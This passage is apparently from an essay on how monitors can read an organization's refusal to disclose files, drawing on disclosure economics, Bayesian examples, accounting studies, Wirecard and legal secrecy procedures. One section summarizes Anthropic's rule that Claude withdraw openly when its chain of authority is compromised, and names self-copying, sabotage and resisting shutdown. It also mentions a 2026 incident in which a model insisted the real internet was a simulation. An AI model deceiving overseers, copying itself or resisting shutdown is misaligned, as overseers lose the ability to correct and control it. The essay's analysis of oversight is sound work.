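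The procedure's weakness is that Anthropic alone decided when evaluators were fit to return. A less scrupulous developer could use the same steps to get rid of an evaluator whose findings it disliked. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who advocate licensed verification, support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which independent bodies would need a licence to verify developers' safety frameworks. A licence would not by itself have closed Irregular's network, but it could let someone other than the developer decide whether an evaluator was competent. Freedman and Hadfield also point out that the public knows about the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

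### When a wrongdoer makes the same complaint

One objection is that a dishonest organization will also call its overseer corrupt or incompetent. Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020, responded to reports of fraud by accusing the journalists of helping speculators. An accusation against the overseer is therefore not enough to justify a refusal, since any fraudster could make one.

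The objection is correct that a monitor should give the accusation little weight until somebody produces evidence. But who made it isn't a reason to ignore it. Whether an overseer is defective is a separate question from whether the organization is hiding something, and in Iraq both were true. Western officials were wrong to dismiss the spying claims as Iraqi propaganda, and the later reports of spying didn't prove that Iraq had been candid.

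A complaint about the overseer is often easier to check than a claim about a secret file, because the evidence lies outside the organization's control. The monitor can find out whether a camera system contains an extra receiver without reading Iraq's weapons records. She can ask the organization to name the device, the leak or the conflict of interest, and then investigate it herself. If the organization can only say that the inspectors are "biased", she has nothing to investigate and no reason to excuse the refusal.

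An overseer can also test an organization's objection by offering a substitute. Suppose a bank says that an examiner is too friendly with a rival, and the regulator proposes three others from different offices. If the bank's objection is sincere, it should accept one of them. If it finds a new reason to reject each one, it probably objects to being examined at all. The test works best if the bank doesn't choose the substitute, since it might pick a lenient one. The test works badly when the whole inspectorate is corrupt.

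The timing of a complaint about an inspector slightly helps in judging whether it is true. A complaint the organization made in writing before the inspector asked for anything awkward is more credible than one made the day after. But people often discover a conflict of interest only when an inspection goes badly, so a late complaint may still be true.

### Refusing openly

An organization with a real complaint about its overseer can act on it without deceiving anyone. It tells the overseer what it is refusing and why, in enough detail for someone else to check its reasons. It keeps the disputed records intact and takes the dispute to a court, a legislature or another overseer without waiting to be forced.

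Keeping the records matters most, because the other steps lose their value without it. An overseer that wins in court after two years can still find out what happened, but only if the organization has kept the files. An organization that fears its own staff may tamper with the files, or that others will suspect it of tampering, can deposit a sealed copy with a court or notary on the day it refuses access.

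Concealment also deprives an honest organization of its defence. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company lied to a corrupt inspector or an honest one, so when the lie comes out, few people will believe that the inspector was the reason for it. The corrupt inspector may also keep his post, since nobody has reported him to the people who could remove him.

Open refusal is riskier than this suggests when the overseer can retaliate. A small company may lose its licence while it waits for a judge. If the law lets a regulator close a business at once, the business may reasonably hand over the material under protest and sue afterwards, provided a court can repair the harm from disclosure. Money may be enough to repair the theft of a customer list, but no court can repair the exposure of an informant's name.

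Sometimes there is no honest authority left to appeal to. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance blew up part of Amsterdam's population registry because the German occupiers were using such records to find Jews. They destroyed records without announcing it first, and hardly anyone today thinks they were wrong. The case shows that the duty to refuse openly depends on there being courts or other authorities that can act on the refusal. It does not justify hiding or destroying records when a company can sue its regulator or an agency can complain to a parliament.

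### Anthropic's rule for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a published statement of the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, addresses a similar situation, in which the model's normal chain of authority breaks down. That chain runs from Anthropic to the businesses that use the model and then to individual users. A thief might have copied the model weights, for example, or someone at Anthropic might be training the model without authorization. The document says that if Claude has strong evidence of such a breakdown, it should openly withdraw its help and become passive. It should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic asks for the same conduct if its own official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct.

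The rule resembles open refusal by an organization, but it requires less explanation, since Claude must make clear that it isn't helping but doesn't have to say why. It also allows less action. A company can take its complaint to court, whereas Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to essentially rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization. The rule also makes no exception for a case like the Amsterdam registry, where deceiving the authorities would be right.

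The main argument for such a strict rule is that nobody can yet verify a model's judgement about whether its overseers are compromised. A thief could show it forged evidence that Anthropic had become corrupt. If the rule allowed lying to corrupt overseers, people who caught a model lying could not easily tell whether it had resisted a thief or gone wrong by itself. In the worst of the 2026 incidents, a model kept asserting that the real internet was a simulation. A model that can misread its surroundings in a way that suits its task might also persuade itself that an inconvenient overseer is illegitimate.

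The drawback of this rule is that if thieves did control Claude, a passive Claude would refuse to work for them but would not mislead them or raise the alarm, and they might retrain it until it obeyed. The company therefore relies on people to discover and stop the theft, which they can do only if they keep control of the weights or notice quickly when they have lost it.

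## What a refusal tells a monitor

A monitor can learn something from an organization's refusal to open a file. Since about 1980, economists have modeled how much she can learn, and accounting researchers have tested some of the economists' ideas on company data.

### Silence as an admission

Suppose every hospital in a region has an internal safety score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A hospital can show its score to the regulator for free but can't forge it. If none do, the regulator's best guess for each is the average, 0.5. Every hospital that scores above 0.5 then gains by showing its score. The remaining hospitals now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 show theirs too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. This continues until every hospital with a score above 0 has shown it.

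Economists call this the unraveling result. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that any withheld facts are very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. If real organizations behaved this way, a monitor could treat every refusal as a sign that the organization was hiding something very unfavourable, and organizations would soon stop refusing.

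The proof assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Either assumption can fail when a regulator deals with a hospital or a ministry.

### When disclosure is costly

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the profit a company loses when a rival learns its methods. In his model, as Zhu's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015) summarizes it, a manager releases information above some threshold of quality and withholds information below it.

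Suppose showing the score costs each hospital *c*, in the same units as the score, and the regulator knows this. If hospitals with scores below a threshold *t* stay silent, their average score is *t*/2, and the regulator rates each of them at that level. A hospital exactly at the threshold is indifferent between showing its score, which leaves it with *t* − *c*, and staying silent, which gives it *t*/2. Setting the two equal gives *t* = 2*c*.

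| Cost of disclosure | Hospitals stay silent below | Share that stay silent | Average score of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | All | 0.5 |

If disclosure costs 0.1, a hospital that scores 0.15 would be left with only 0.05 after disclosing, so it accepts the rating of 0.1 that comes with silence. It can truthfully say that disclosure costs too much. But the silent hospitals still average 0.1, against 0.5 for all hospitals, so the regulator is right to think worse of them. Even when disclosure has a real cost, silence is evidence of a low score, unless the cost is so high that no hospital discloses.

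The model also shows why organizations exaggerate the harm that access would do. Suppose the true harm is 0.1 but hospitals have persuaded the regulator that it is 0.3. She then rates silent hospitals at 0.3 instead of 0.1. Hospitals with scores up to 0.4 stay silent, and their scores average only 0.2, so she overrates them as a group.

She can correct this by lowering the cost herself. If her promise to keep the scores confidential cuts the cost from 0.3 to 0.02, the hospitals that still refuse should have an average score of 0.02.

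### When the organization may not know

A hospital may have no score to show, perhaps because it never ran the assessment. Milgrom's buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", but real overseers usually can't. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that uncertainty about whether an organization has anything to report also stops the unraveling, because overseers can't tell silent organizations with bad news from those with no news.

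Suppose again that disclosure is free, but a share *q* of hospitals have no score, and the regulator can't tell which. Hospitals with a score withhold it if it is below *t* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). If a quarter have no score, the threshold is 1/3, and half of the silent hospitals are hiding a bad score while the rest truly have none.

The overseer can make this excuse less plausible by requiring organizations to make and keep records. If only 1% of hospitals could plausibly lack a score, the threshold falls to about 0.09. But the rule has to require organizations to carry out the assessment as well as file the result. Otherwise a manager who expects a bad result can skip the assessment and later truthfully claim to have no information.

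### Refusing an open channel and refusing a safe one

A monitor often needs to know only whether an organization is drifting or sound, which is a simpler question than what a hospital's exact score is. She can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how far a refusal should change her mind. The numbers in the following example are assumptions.

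Suppose a monitor oversees 1,000 organizations, of which 5% are drifting. She asks all of them for full access, with the right to copy and circulate what she finds. Of the 50 drifting organizations, 80% refuse, which makes 40. Of the 950 sound ones, 30% refuse because they worry about leaks, which makes 285. So 40 of the 325 organizations that refuse are drifting, or about 12%. A refusal more than doubles the probability that an organization is drifting, but nearly nine in ten of those that refuse are sound.

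She then offers those 325 a closed review, in which a neutral person with a security clearance reads the file and passes none of it on. Suppose that 70% of the drifting organizations refuse this too, but only 5% of the sound ones, since the offer removes most of what the sound ones were worried about. Then 28 drifting organizations and about 14 sound ones have refused both offers, so there is a 66% chance that an organization refusing both is drifting.

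The likelihood ratio measures how strong each refusal is as evidence of drift. It is the probability that a drifting organization refuses, divided by the probability that a sound one does. For full access it is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. For closed review it is 0.7/0.05, or 14. If she had offered only closed review from the start, with the same refusal rates, a refusal would have raised the probability of drift from 5% to 42%. Refusing closed review is much stronger evidence than refusing full access because closed review is safe, so a sound organization has much less reason to refuse it.

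Accepting closed review also tells the monitor something, even before the neutral reader opens a file. Of the roughly 283 organizations that refuse full access but accept closed review, 12 are drifting. That is about 4%, slightly below her starting estimate.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of drift after refusing full access | After also refusing closed review |
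|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 12% | 66% |
| Only 1% of organizations are drifting | 3% | 27% |
| 20% are drifting | 40% | 90% |
| Sound organizations refuse full access as often as drifting ones (80%) | 5% | 42% |
| Sound organizations refuse closed review 20% of the time | 12% | 33% |
| Sound organizations refuse closed review half the time | 12% | 16% |
| Drifting organizations refuse closed review only 30% of the time | 12% | 46% |

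A weapons laboratory, which would refuse full access whether or not it was drifting, probably belongs in the fourth row. The monitor can still learn a lot from how the laboratory responds to closed review.

The result depends heavily on how often sound organizations refuse closed review, and 5% may be too low. A company might have good reason to distrust the neutral reader, or its lawyers might fear that showing a document to one outsider would weaken its right to withhold it from others. The two refusals may also have a common cause. A company with a blanket policy of showing its files to nobody will refuse both full access and closed review, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Some refusals come from motives the monitor hasn't thought of, as when Iraq obstructed inspectors although it no longer had the stockpiles they were looking for.

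A 66% chance that the organization is unsound is a good reason to press for the file, but a poor reason to dismiss the directors, because there is still about a one-in-three chance that the organization is sound.

Organizations will also adapt once they know how the monitor reasons. A drifting organization may remove the worst pages from its file and then accept closed review. Acceptance would then be less reassuring than the example suggests, and the neutral reader would have to check that the file is complete.

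### Companies that hid the profits of a division

Replacing invented refusal rates with real ones would require seeing what organizations had hidden. A change in American accounting rules let researchers do something close to this. Until the late 1990s, companies had wide latitude in how they divided their business into segments when reporting profits. A company with a very profitable division and a failing one could publish a single profit figure for both. *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm* shows that companies can still combine figures this way even where the unraveling result holds for the firm as a whole, so investors learn the firm's total profit but not each division's.

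A new standard, SFAS 131, then required companies to report the segments their managers used internally and to restate earlier figures on the same basis. Researchers could therefore compare the original and restated reports for the same year and see which segments a company had been hiding. Berger and Hann (2003) had already used this comparison to study the standard's effects.

In *Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (2007), Berger and Hann tested two motives for hiding segment results. A company that fears competitors would hide its most profitable segments, because high profits attract rivals. Managers who fear their own shareholders would hide the least profitable ones, because poor results invite questions about how they run the business. Both would give the same reason for secrecy while hiding different segments. Berger and Hann found support for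 the second motive and mixed evidence for the first.

However, in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures* (2005), Botosan and Stanford had come to nearly the opposite conclusion about withheld segments. They found no sign that companies had used the old rules to mask poor performance. By hiding segments, these companies had made themselves look worse than their competitors when they weren't, apparently to protect profits in industries with little competition.

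For *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting* (2011), Bens, Berger and Monahan used a better source, the confidential reports that American companies give the Census Bureau on each of their plants. They grouped each company's plants by industry and checked which groups the company had disclosed to investors as separate segments. Companies were more likely to include a group in a larger segment when disclosing it separately would have helped rivals, and also when it would have exposed managers to criticism. The researchers found evidence of the second motive only among companies that reported more than one segment. The study covers only businesses with plants, and the groups are the researchers' own approximation of how a company is organized.

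The most direct test of a stated reason comes from companies that had lobbied against the new standard. *Proprietary Costs, Agency Costs, and the Heterogeneity in the Economic Consequences* compares those that said it would put them at a competitive disadvantage with those that objected on other grounds. Companies in the first group tended to be small, profitable and growing. After they had to disclose, their operating performance worsened relative to that of similar companies, as they had predicted. Companies in the second group performed better afterwards and divided capital more efficiently among their divisions, as one would expect if secrecy had been protecting poor management.

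So the companies that claimed competitive harm seem, on average, to have been sincere. But lobbyists are an unusual group, and very profitable companies often see their profits fall anyway, and comparing them with similar companies may not fully correct for this. The companies also made the claim publicly and before the event, when they could not yet tailor it to an awkward question.

The studies disagree about which motive is more common, and none gives a refusal rate that a monitor could use in Bayes' rule. They do support looking at what kind of information an organization withholds. Fear of rivals explains hiding a success much better than it explains hiding a failure.

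### Redacted contracts

American companies must also publish their important contracts, but they may black out certain terms. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) lists pricing terms, specifications, deadlines and milestone payments among those commonly blacked out. Until 2019 a company had to ask permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It sent the SEC the full text, including the terms it wanted to hide from investors, and argued that those terms were competitively sensitive and that investors didn't need them.

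Investors appear to treat a redaction as a reason for caution. Verrecchia and Weber's *Redacted Disclosure* predicted that trading in a company's shares would become more expensive and thinner after a redaction, because buyers would fear that the seller knew more than they did. According to the summary in Saavedra's *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?* (2023), the data supported this prediction. Companies also redacted less when issuing long-term debt, presumably because lenders would have charged them for the uncertainty.

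*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, a post by Bao, Kim and Su on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an attempt to separate protective redactions from self-serving ones. The researchers could not read the redacted text, so they used short interest as an indicator of bad news. Short interest is the number of shares that traders have borrowed and sold in the hope that the price will fall, and the researchers removed the part that reflects other factors. Companies with high short interest asked for more redactions in the following quarter. Requests made when short interest was high preceded poor profits and share returns, while those made when it was low preceded good ones. The link between short interest and requests was stronger where managers faced less risk of lawsuits and less scrutiny from large investors.

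This suggests that both motives are common, and that a monitor can sometimes tell them apart using information from outside the organization. But the evidence shows only averages. Short sellers can be wrong about a company, and a company they are attacking may have more need to protect its secrets.

Since April 2019, companies have been free to redact without first asking the SEC. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that redactions became more frequent after the change, and SMU's *Redacted* (2023) puts the increase at 23%. Insiders also traded more in their own companies' shares after the companies filed redacted contracts than after they filed complete ones, and the gap widened under the new rule. If the missing terms didn't matter to investors, insiders would have had little to gain from knowing them. But comparing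 the years before and after 2019 can't rule out other causes, and share prices absorbed information at the same speed after the rule changed.

The reason a company gives for withholding terms has also become less informative. Troutman Pepper (2020), a law firm, reports that the SEC then dropped the requirement of competitive harm. A company now has to show only that the terms are not material and that it customarily and actually treats them as private. The second condition concerns only the company's habit, not any harm from disclosure, so it cannot help anyone judge whether the habit is justified.

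Some companies withheld information without telling anybody. Saavedra read a large sample of loan contracts from before the 2019 change and found that almost 73% left out potentially material information, usually by moving the lender's fees into a separate, unpublished letter. Fewer than 1% mentioned a request to the SEC. He obtained seven of the letters and estimated that the hidden fees added about 1.11% of the loan each year to an average interest margin of 2.80%. These figures may not hold for other loans, because he had only seven letters and had chosen a type of contract common among companies short of credit.

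Saavedra concludes that lenders often wanted the fees hidden from their other borrowers, who might have demanded the same terms. A company may therefore leave fees out of the contract it files without having a trade secret to protect or bad news to hide. But companies that paid unusually high interest or had no credit rating were also more likely to omit fees, which fits a wish to hide weakness. A monitor who considers only rivals and misconduct would overlook the lender's reasons for hiding the fees.

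### Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments and was one of the thirty companies in Germany's leading share index. In countries where it had no licence, it relied on partner firms, which were supposed to pay it commissions. These commissions made up much of its reported profit. Short sellers and the Financial Times had questioned its accounts for years, and in October 2019 the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that part of the partner business was fictitious. Wirecard's supervisory board then hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit.

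In its April 2020 report, KPMG said it could not establish whether the partner business had produced the revenue Wirecard claimed for 2016 to 2018. The partners did not provide the transaction data for those years. The trustee who had supposedly held about €1 billion of Wirecard's money did not cooperate, and KPMG lacked adequate bank evidence that the money existed. Wirecard delivered some documents months late and others not at all, and it repeatedly postponed interviews. Many of the documents it did provide were electronic copies whose authenticity KPMG couldn't check.

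Each of these gaps could have had an innocent explanation. The partners were separate companies that had no obligation to KPMG, and a trustee may have his own reasons for not cooperating. But Wirecard could disclose information to KPMG very safely, because it had chosen the auditor and the auditor had a duty of confidentiality. The central question was whether money was in a bank account, and a sound company could have had its bank confirm the balance directly without revealing any trade secret. Few sound companies would fail to provide that confirmation over six months, so the failure was strong evidence against Wirecard even though KPMG had found no proof of fraud.

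But a few days before the audit report was published, Wirecard told investors that the audit had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. Once investors could read the report themselves, the shares fell by about a quarter in a day. In June, Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. Two banks in the Philippines said that documents saying they held the money were false. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020.

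EY had approved Wirecard's accounts in earlier years, and the Financial Times reported that EY had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly. Unlike Milgrom's salesman, who can't lie, people at Wirecard could supply forged papers. An overseer who watches only for refusals will miss an organization that hands over false records.

The German financial regulator, BaFin, had focused on Wirecard's critics. In February 2019, after the Financial Times reported on suspected fraud in the company's Singapore office, BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

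BaFin had some reason for concern, since short sellers profit when a price falls and had attacked Wirecard before. In February 2019 it had also asked a private accounting panel to examine the company's books, but the panel was still working when Wirecard collapsed. BaFin considered itself responsible for supervising only Wirecard's banking subsidiary.

BaFin mistakenly treated the critics' financial interest as a reason to doubt their facts. A short seller loses money if the company is sound, so his bet shows at least that he believes his claims. Results from Bao and colleagues suggest that such bets contain information about what managers are hiding. BaFin could have investigated manipulation and still asked for the bank confirmation that would have settled the main question.

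### Signs a monitor can observe

A monitor who can't read a file can still look at how the organization withholds it. Each of the following patterns is probably more common among organizations that protect themselves from correction, though sound organizations show them too.

**Releasing only good news.** Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to absorb only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has heard. If a company runs 50 safety tests whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its five best results will average about 0.94, although all 50 average 0.5. But reporting only good news is not a clear sign of a problem, because any summary leaves things out and honest companies advertise too. Silence about good news is also ambiguous. In a model by Rick Harbaugh and Theodore To (2005),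 announcing an achievement can make the announcer look bad, because those with the fewest other achievements are the most eager to mention it. The monitor can ask how many tests the company ran and choose which five to read.

**Changing grounds.** Suppose a ministry refuses to release a file in March because it contains a supplier's trade secrets. The overseer offers to sign a confidentiality agreement, and in May the ministry cites staff privacy instead. The ministry may be looking for any reason to refuse. But one file can contain both trade secrets and personal details, and officials may notice the second problem only when they prepare the file for release. The overseer can ask whether officials could have known of the privacy problem in March, and whether it affects the same pages as the trade secrets. If it affects only four pages out of ninety, the ministry can hand over the rest.

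If a factory has let inspectors read its maintenance logs for three years and locks them a week after somebody asks about an accident, the timing suggests that the logs contain the answer. But the restriction may still be justified, either because the question prompted the first careful look at material that should never have been open or because the accident revealed a new danger. Anthropic had a reason of this kind when it paused outside cyber evaluations in July 2026. A restriction that responds to a real danger should cover everything that poses the same danger, including material nobody has asked about, and should leave older records intact.

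**Showing rivals or investors what overseers may not see.** A start-up that lets twenty potential investors read its test results can hardly refuse a regulator for fear of leaks, unless the investors saw only a summary or signed agreements that the regulator can't sign because the law obliges it to publish its files. The regulator can ask for exactly what the investors saw, on the closest terms the law allows. A start-up worried only about leaks has little reason to refuse that request.

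Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but only if they have separate causes. Four independent signs, each twice as likely in a drifting organization as in a sound one, raise the probability of drift from 5% to 46%. But suppose a new head of legal affairs, in her first month, closes the logs, rewrites the grounds for refusal and tells staff to publish only favourable results. Because these three changes have the same cause, they count as one sign, and if that sign is also only twice as likely in a drifting organization, the probability rises only to about 10%.

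## Legal procedures for testing a claim of confidentiality

An organization can make a monitor suspicious by delivering files late or changing its reasons for withholding them, but someone still has to compare the claim of confidentiality with the document to decide whether it deserves protection. Courts have long done this in disputes over official secrets and lawyers' advice. Their procedures range from reading a list of the withheld material to giving the overseer the whole file, and judges usually try the less intrusive ones first.

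### An itemized index

In the early 1970s Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the US Civil Service Commission for its reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused and, when he sued, told the court in general terms that the Freedom of Information Act exempted the reports. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this was not enough. Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen, so the judge would have had to search them for the exempt parts. An agency therefore lost nothing by claiming that all of its material was exempt. The court required an index that matched each claimed exemption to a particular part of a document.

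Suppose a water company withholds parts of its file on a burst main from a safety regulator. Its index might contain these entries:

| Document | Withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email, chief engineer to director, 3 May, 2 pages | All | Confidential |
| Inspection report, 9 May, 31 pages | Pages 12–14 | Valve locations, which a saboteur could use to cut off supply |

The regulator can test the second reason by asking whether the valves are visible from the street, and she can have the other 28 pages immediately. The first entry names no harm, so she can reject it as it stands. She also learns from it that the engineer wrote to the director six days before the inspection, and she can ask both of them about the message.

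The organization writes the index, which gives it several ways to cheat. It can paste a stock phrase beside every document, bury one important email among 5,000 routine entries, or leave the email out. Even an accurate index can give away a secret. If an entry reads "report from informant", criminals learn that an informant exists. A court may then accept a vaguer public index and read a fuller one in private.

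### A statement under oath

An index usually comes with a sworn statement in which a named official explains what harm disclosure would do. In the United States, an official who deliberately lies in such a statement can face up to five years in prison. The oath is most useful when the official has read the documents and swears to facts that someone could later check, such as how many people hold copies.

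Judges often decide a case on these statements alone. In a brief defending a refusal to confirm or deny that records existed, the CIA (2021) argued that its good-faith declaration was enough for the court to rule without a trial. But the important part of such a declaration is mostly a forecast of harm, and it is very hard to convict anyone of perjury for a forecast. A statement can also be literally true and still mislead, as the heirs in *Reynolds* said of the Air Force's affidavit.

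Sometimes a statement to the court is false. In *Islamic Shura Council of Southern California v. FBI*, Muslim groups and individuals had asked for the FBI's records about them. The government's declarations led Judge Cormac Carney to believe that it had found only a limited number of documents. When he asked to see them in private, the government told him it had many more. In 2011 he published a ruling that the government had misled him and that national security gave it no right to do so. He also concluded that the government could lawfully withhold the information. Carney later ordered the government to pay some of the other side's legal costs, but an appeals court overturned the award on procedural grounds.

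### Closed review

Judge Carney discovered the truth through closed review. In this procedure, the organization gives the judge the disputed documents, often with a secret explanation. The judge then decides whether it must release all, some or none of them, and may say little in public about why. Since 1974 the Freedom of Information Act has expressly let judges review records this way, even classified ones.

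Closed review catches crude abuses well, such as a secrecy stamp on a newspaper cutting. It works less well when assessing the harm from disclosure requires technical knowledge, because the judge hears only from the side that wants secrecy and may not know, for example, that a supposedly secret valve design appears in a textbook. The organization can also overwhelm the judge with documents or hand over an incomplete file, so the judge should check the file against the index and ask about any gaps in the numbering.

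### The crime-fraud exception

Legal privilege protects a client's confidential conversations with a lawyer, so that people can ask for advice frankly. It does not cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. But the best evidence of that purpose may be in the conversation, so a judge has to decide whether to examine it without knowing what it contains.

In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Internal Revenue Service was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology. It wanted tapes that a Los Angeles court was holding from another lawsuit, and the church claimed privilege. The US Supreme Court held that a judge may listen to such tapes in private, but only after the side asking for this presents facts that would give a reasonable person a good-faith belief that listening may reveal evidence of crime or fraud that would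 defeat the privilege. Even then the judge may decline, for instance because there is too much material or because it matters too little. The Court feared that reviewing material whenever somebody asked would invite groundless requests and make clients less frank with their lawyers.

A judge needs less evidence to read the documents privately than to order their disclosure, which is sensible because a private reading does much less harm. In the water company's case, testimony that the director had asked a lawyer how to backdate an inspection would probably be enough to justify a private reading. The company's refusal to hand over the documents would not be enough on its own, because everyone who claims privilege refuses.

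Companies can try to extend the privilege by involving a lawyer in ordinary business. In its antitrust case over Google's search engine, the US Justice Department complained in 2022 that Google had taught employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails and ask for advice, so that the emails would look privileged. Google disputed this, and the judge declined to punish the company. The exception would apply to such emails only if they furthered a crime or fraud, and it doesn't cover honest advice about past wrongdoing. But privilege protects only the conversation with the lawyer, so a regulator can still ask the engineer what happened to the pipe.

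### Special advocates

Britain has tried to make closed hearings less one-sided. In 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found fault with Britain's procedure for deporting people on national security grounds, the country introduced special advocates. These security-cleared lawyers read the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of a person who may not see it. They also argue that the government should disclose more. The judge decides whether it must, and the person may receive a short summary, called a gist.

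In 2006 one special advocate happened to be working on two deportation cases. He noticed that the secret evidence in the two cases conflicted about who had used a false passport. Neither suspect could have spotted this, and a judge who heard only one of the cases would probably have missed it too.

Once an advocate has read the secret file, he generally can't discuss the case with the person he represents without permission. If the file places that person at a meeting in Leeds, the advocate can't ask him whether he was there. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must learn enough of the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The government can withdraw an allegation instead of revealing it. An overseer such as a regulator would have less trouble with the ban on communication, because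 it can brief an advocate thoroughly beforehand on what to look for.

### Letting the regulator read privileged files

An organization that would otherwise show its regulator everything may hold back privileged documents, because sharing them with one outsider can end its right to withhold them from others. The telephone company Qwest gave US authorities about 220,000 pages of privileged material during a fraud investigation, under confidentiality agreements. Shareholders who were suing Qwest then demanded the same pages, and in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that Qwest had given up its right to withhold them. The ruling gives lawyers good reason to advise even honest clients against sharing privileged documents with regulators.

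Congress removed this danger for banks with a law passed in the same year, which lets a bank give privileged material to its regulator and keep the privilege against others. Critics say such rules let a company win favour with the authorities while keeping the evidence from the people it harmed, but those people would not have received the evidence if the company had refused to share it with anyone. A worse problem is that the company may share only the memos that make it look good, so the regulator should ask for everything on a subject.

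The rule also makes refusals more informative. Fear of losing privilege is one reason sound organizations refuse even a safe review, and a non-waiver law removes that reason.

### How often an appeals panel disagrees

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel provides the best available figures on how well official secrecy holds up on review. President Clinton created the panel in 1995, and anyone who has asked an American agency to declassify a particular document can appeal to it. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council staff. The CIA can vote on cases involving its own information. The panel's rules, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, require a majority of the members present to reverse an agency's decision. The agency's head then has 60 days to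 appeal to the President.

The table combines figures from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) and the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supplies the panel's staff.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Upheld |
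|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Over its first 23 years, the panel released at least part of three in four documents. In *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy*, Aftergood (2009) found this record astonishing because the panel had in effect overruled one of its own member agencies in each of those cases. But a partial release can include anything from a few words to nearly the whole document. In 2024, the 20 documents released in full made up only 140 of the 436 pages the panel reviewed.

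People choose what to appeal, so the figures don't show that three-quarters of all American secrets are unjustified. A historian who waits years for one document will pick one that matters to her and that she expects to get released. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) says that a small group of researchers dominates the process. Three of them account for 412 of the documents that the panel decided between 2015 and 2019, and the panel released at least part of 363 of these, or 88%. The panel also takes cases out of order, giving some priority to old appeals, first-time appellants and issues it hasn't ruled on before.

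The passage of time also helps the appellant. In 2024 the panel released papers about American involvement in Laos in 1961. An agency could have been right to keep such papers secret in 1970, and could even have had a fair case when it last refused, some years before the panel ruled. Often the agency has not made a decision. An appellant may go to the panel if an agency fails to answer a request within a year, or an internal appeal within 180 days. More than half of the waiting appeals exist because an agency missed such a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), so releasing a document in one of those cases corrects the agency's delay more than its judgement.

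The backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, and in August 2026 it still exceeded 1,200. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 for other reasons and received 34 new ones. At that rate it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. On 31 August 2026 the panel released 38 Justice Department documents from 1950 to 1975, in an appeal whose case number dates from 2008.

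An agency that wants to keep a document secret can therefore delay a decision for a long time by not answering the request. Under the procedures that ISOO (2026) issued in August, the panel may send a neglected request back to the agency, which then has another year to decide. The procedures set no penalty for missing the second deadline, although LLRX had called for penalties for agencies slow to hand records to the panel. They also require agencies to rewrite their classification guides to match the panel's rulings. This requirement could matter more than the individual releases, since Unredacted, a blog on government secrecy, had complained that some agencies hardly changed their practices after losing.

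### Refusing to confirm or deny

None of these procedures works well if an organization won't say whether the document exists. The Office of Government Information Services (2024) traces this refusal, which lawyers call a Glomar response, to the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The press had reported the project, but the government had not acknowledged it. When a journalist asked for records, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having any, and added that "hypothetically, if such information were to exist, the subject matter would be classified".

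A refusal to confirm or deny that records exist protects a secret only if the agency gives the same answer whether or not it has records. If the CIA admitted having no records whenever it had none, everyone would take a refusal to mean that it had some. If an agency refuses equally often in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a monitor learns nothing from the refusal about whether records exist.

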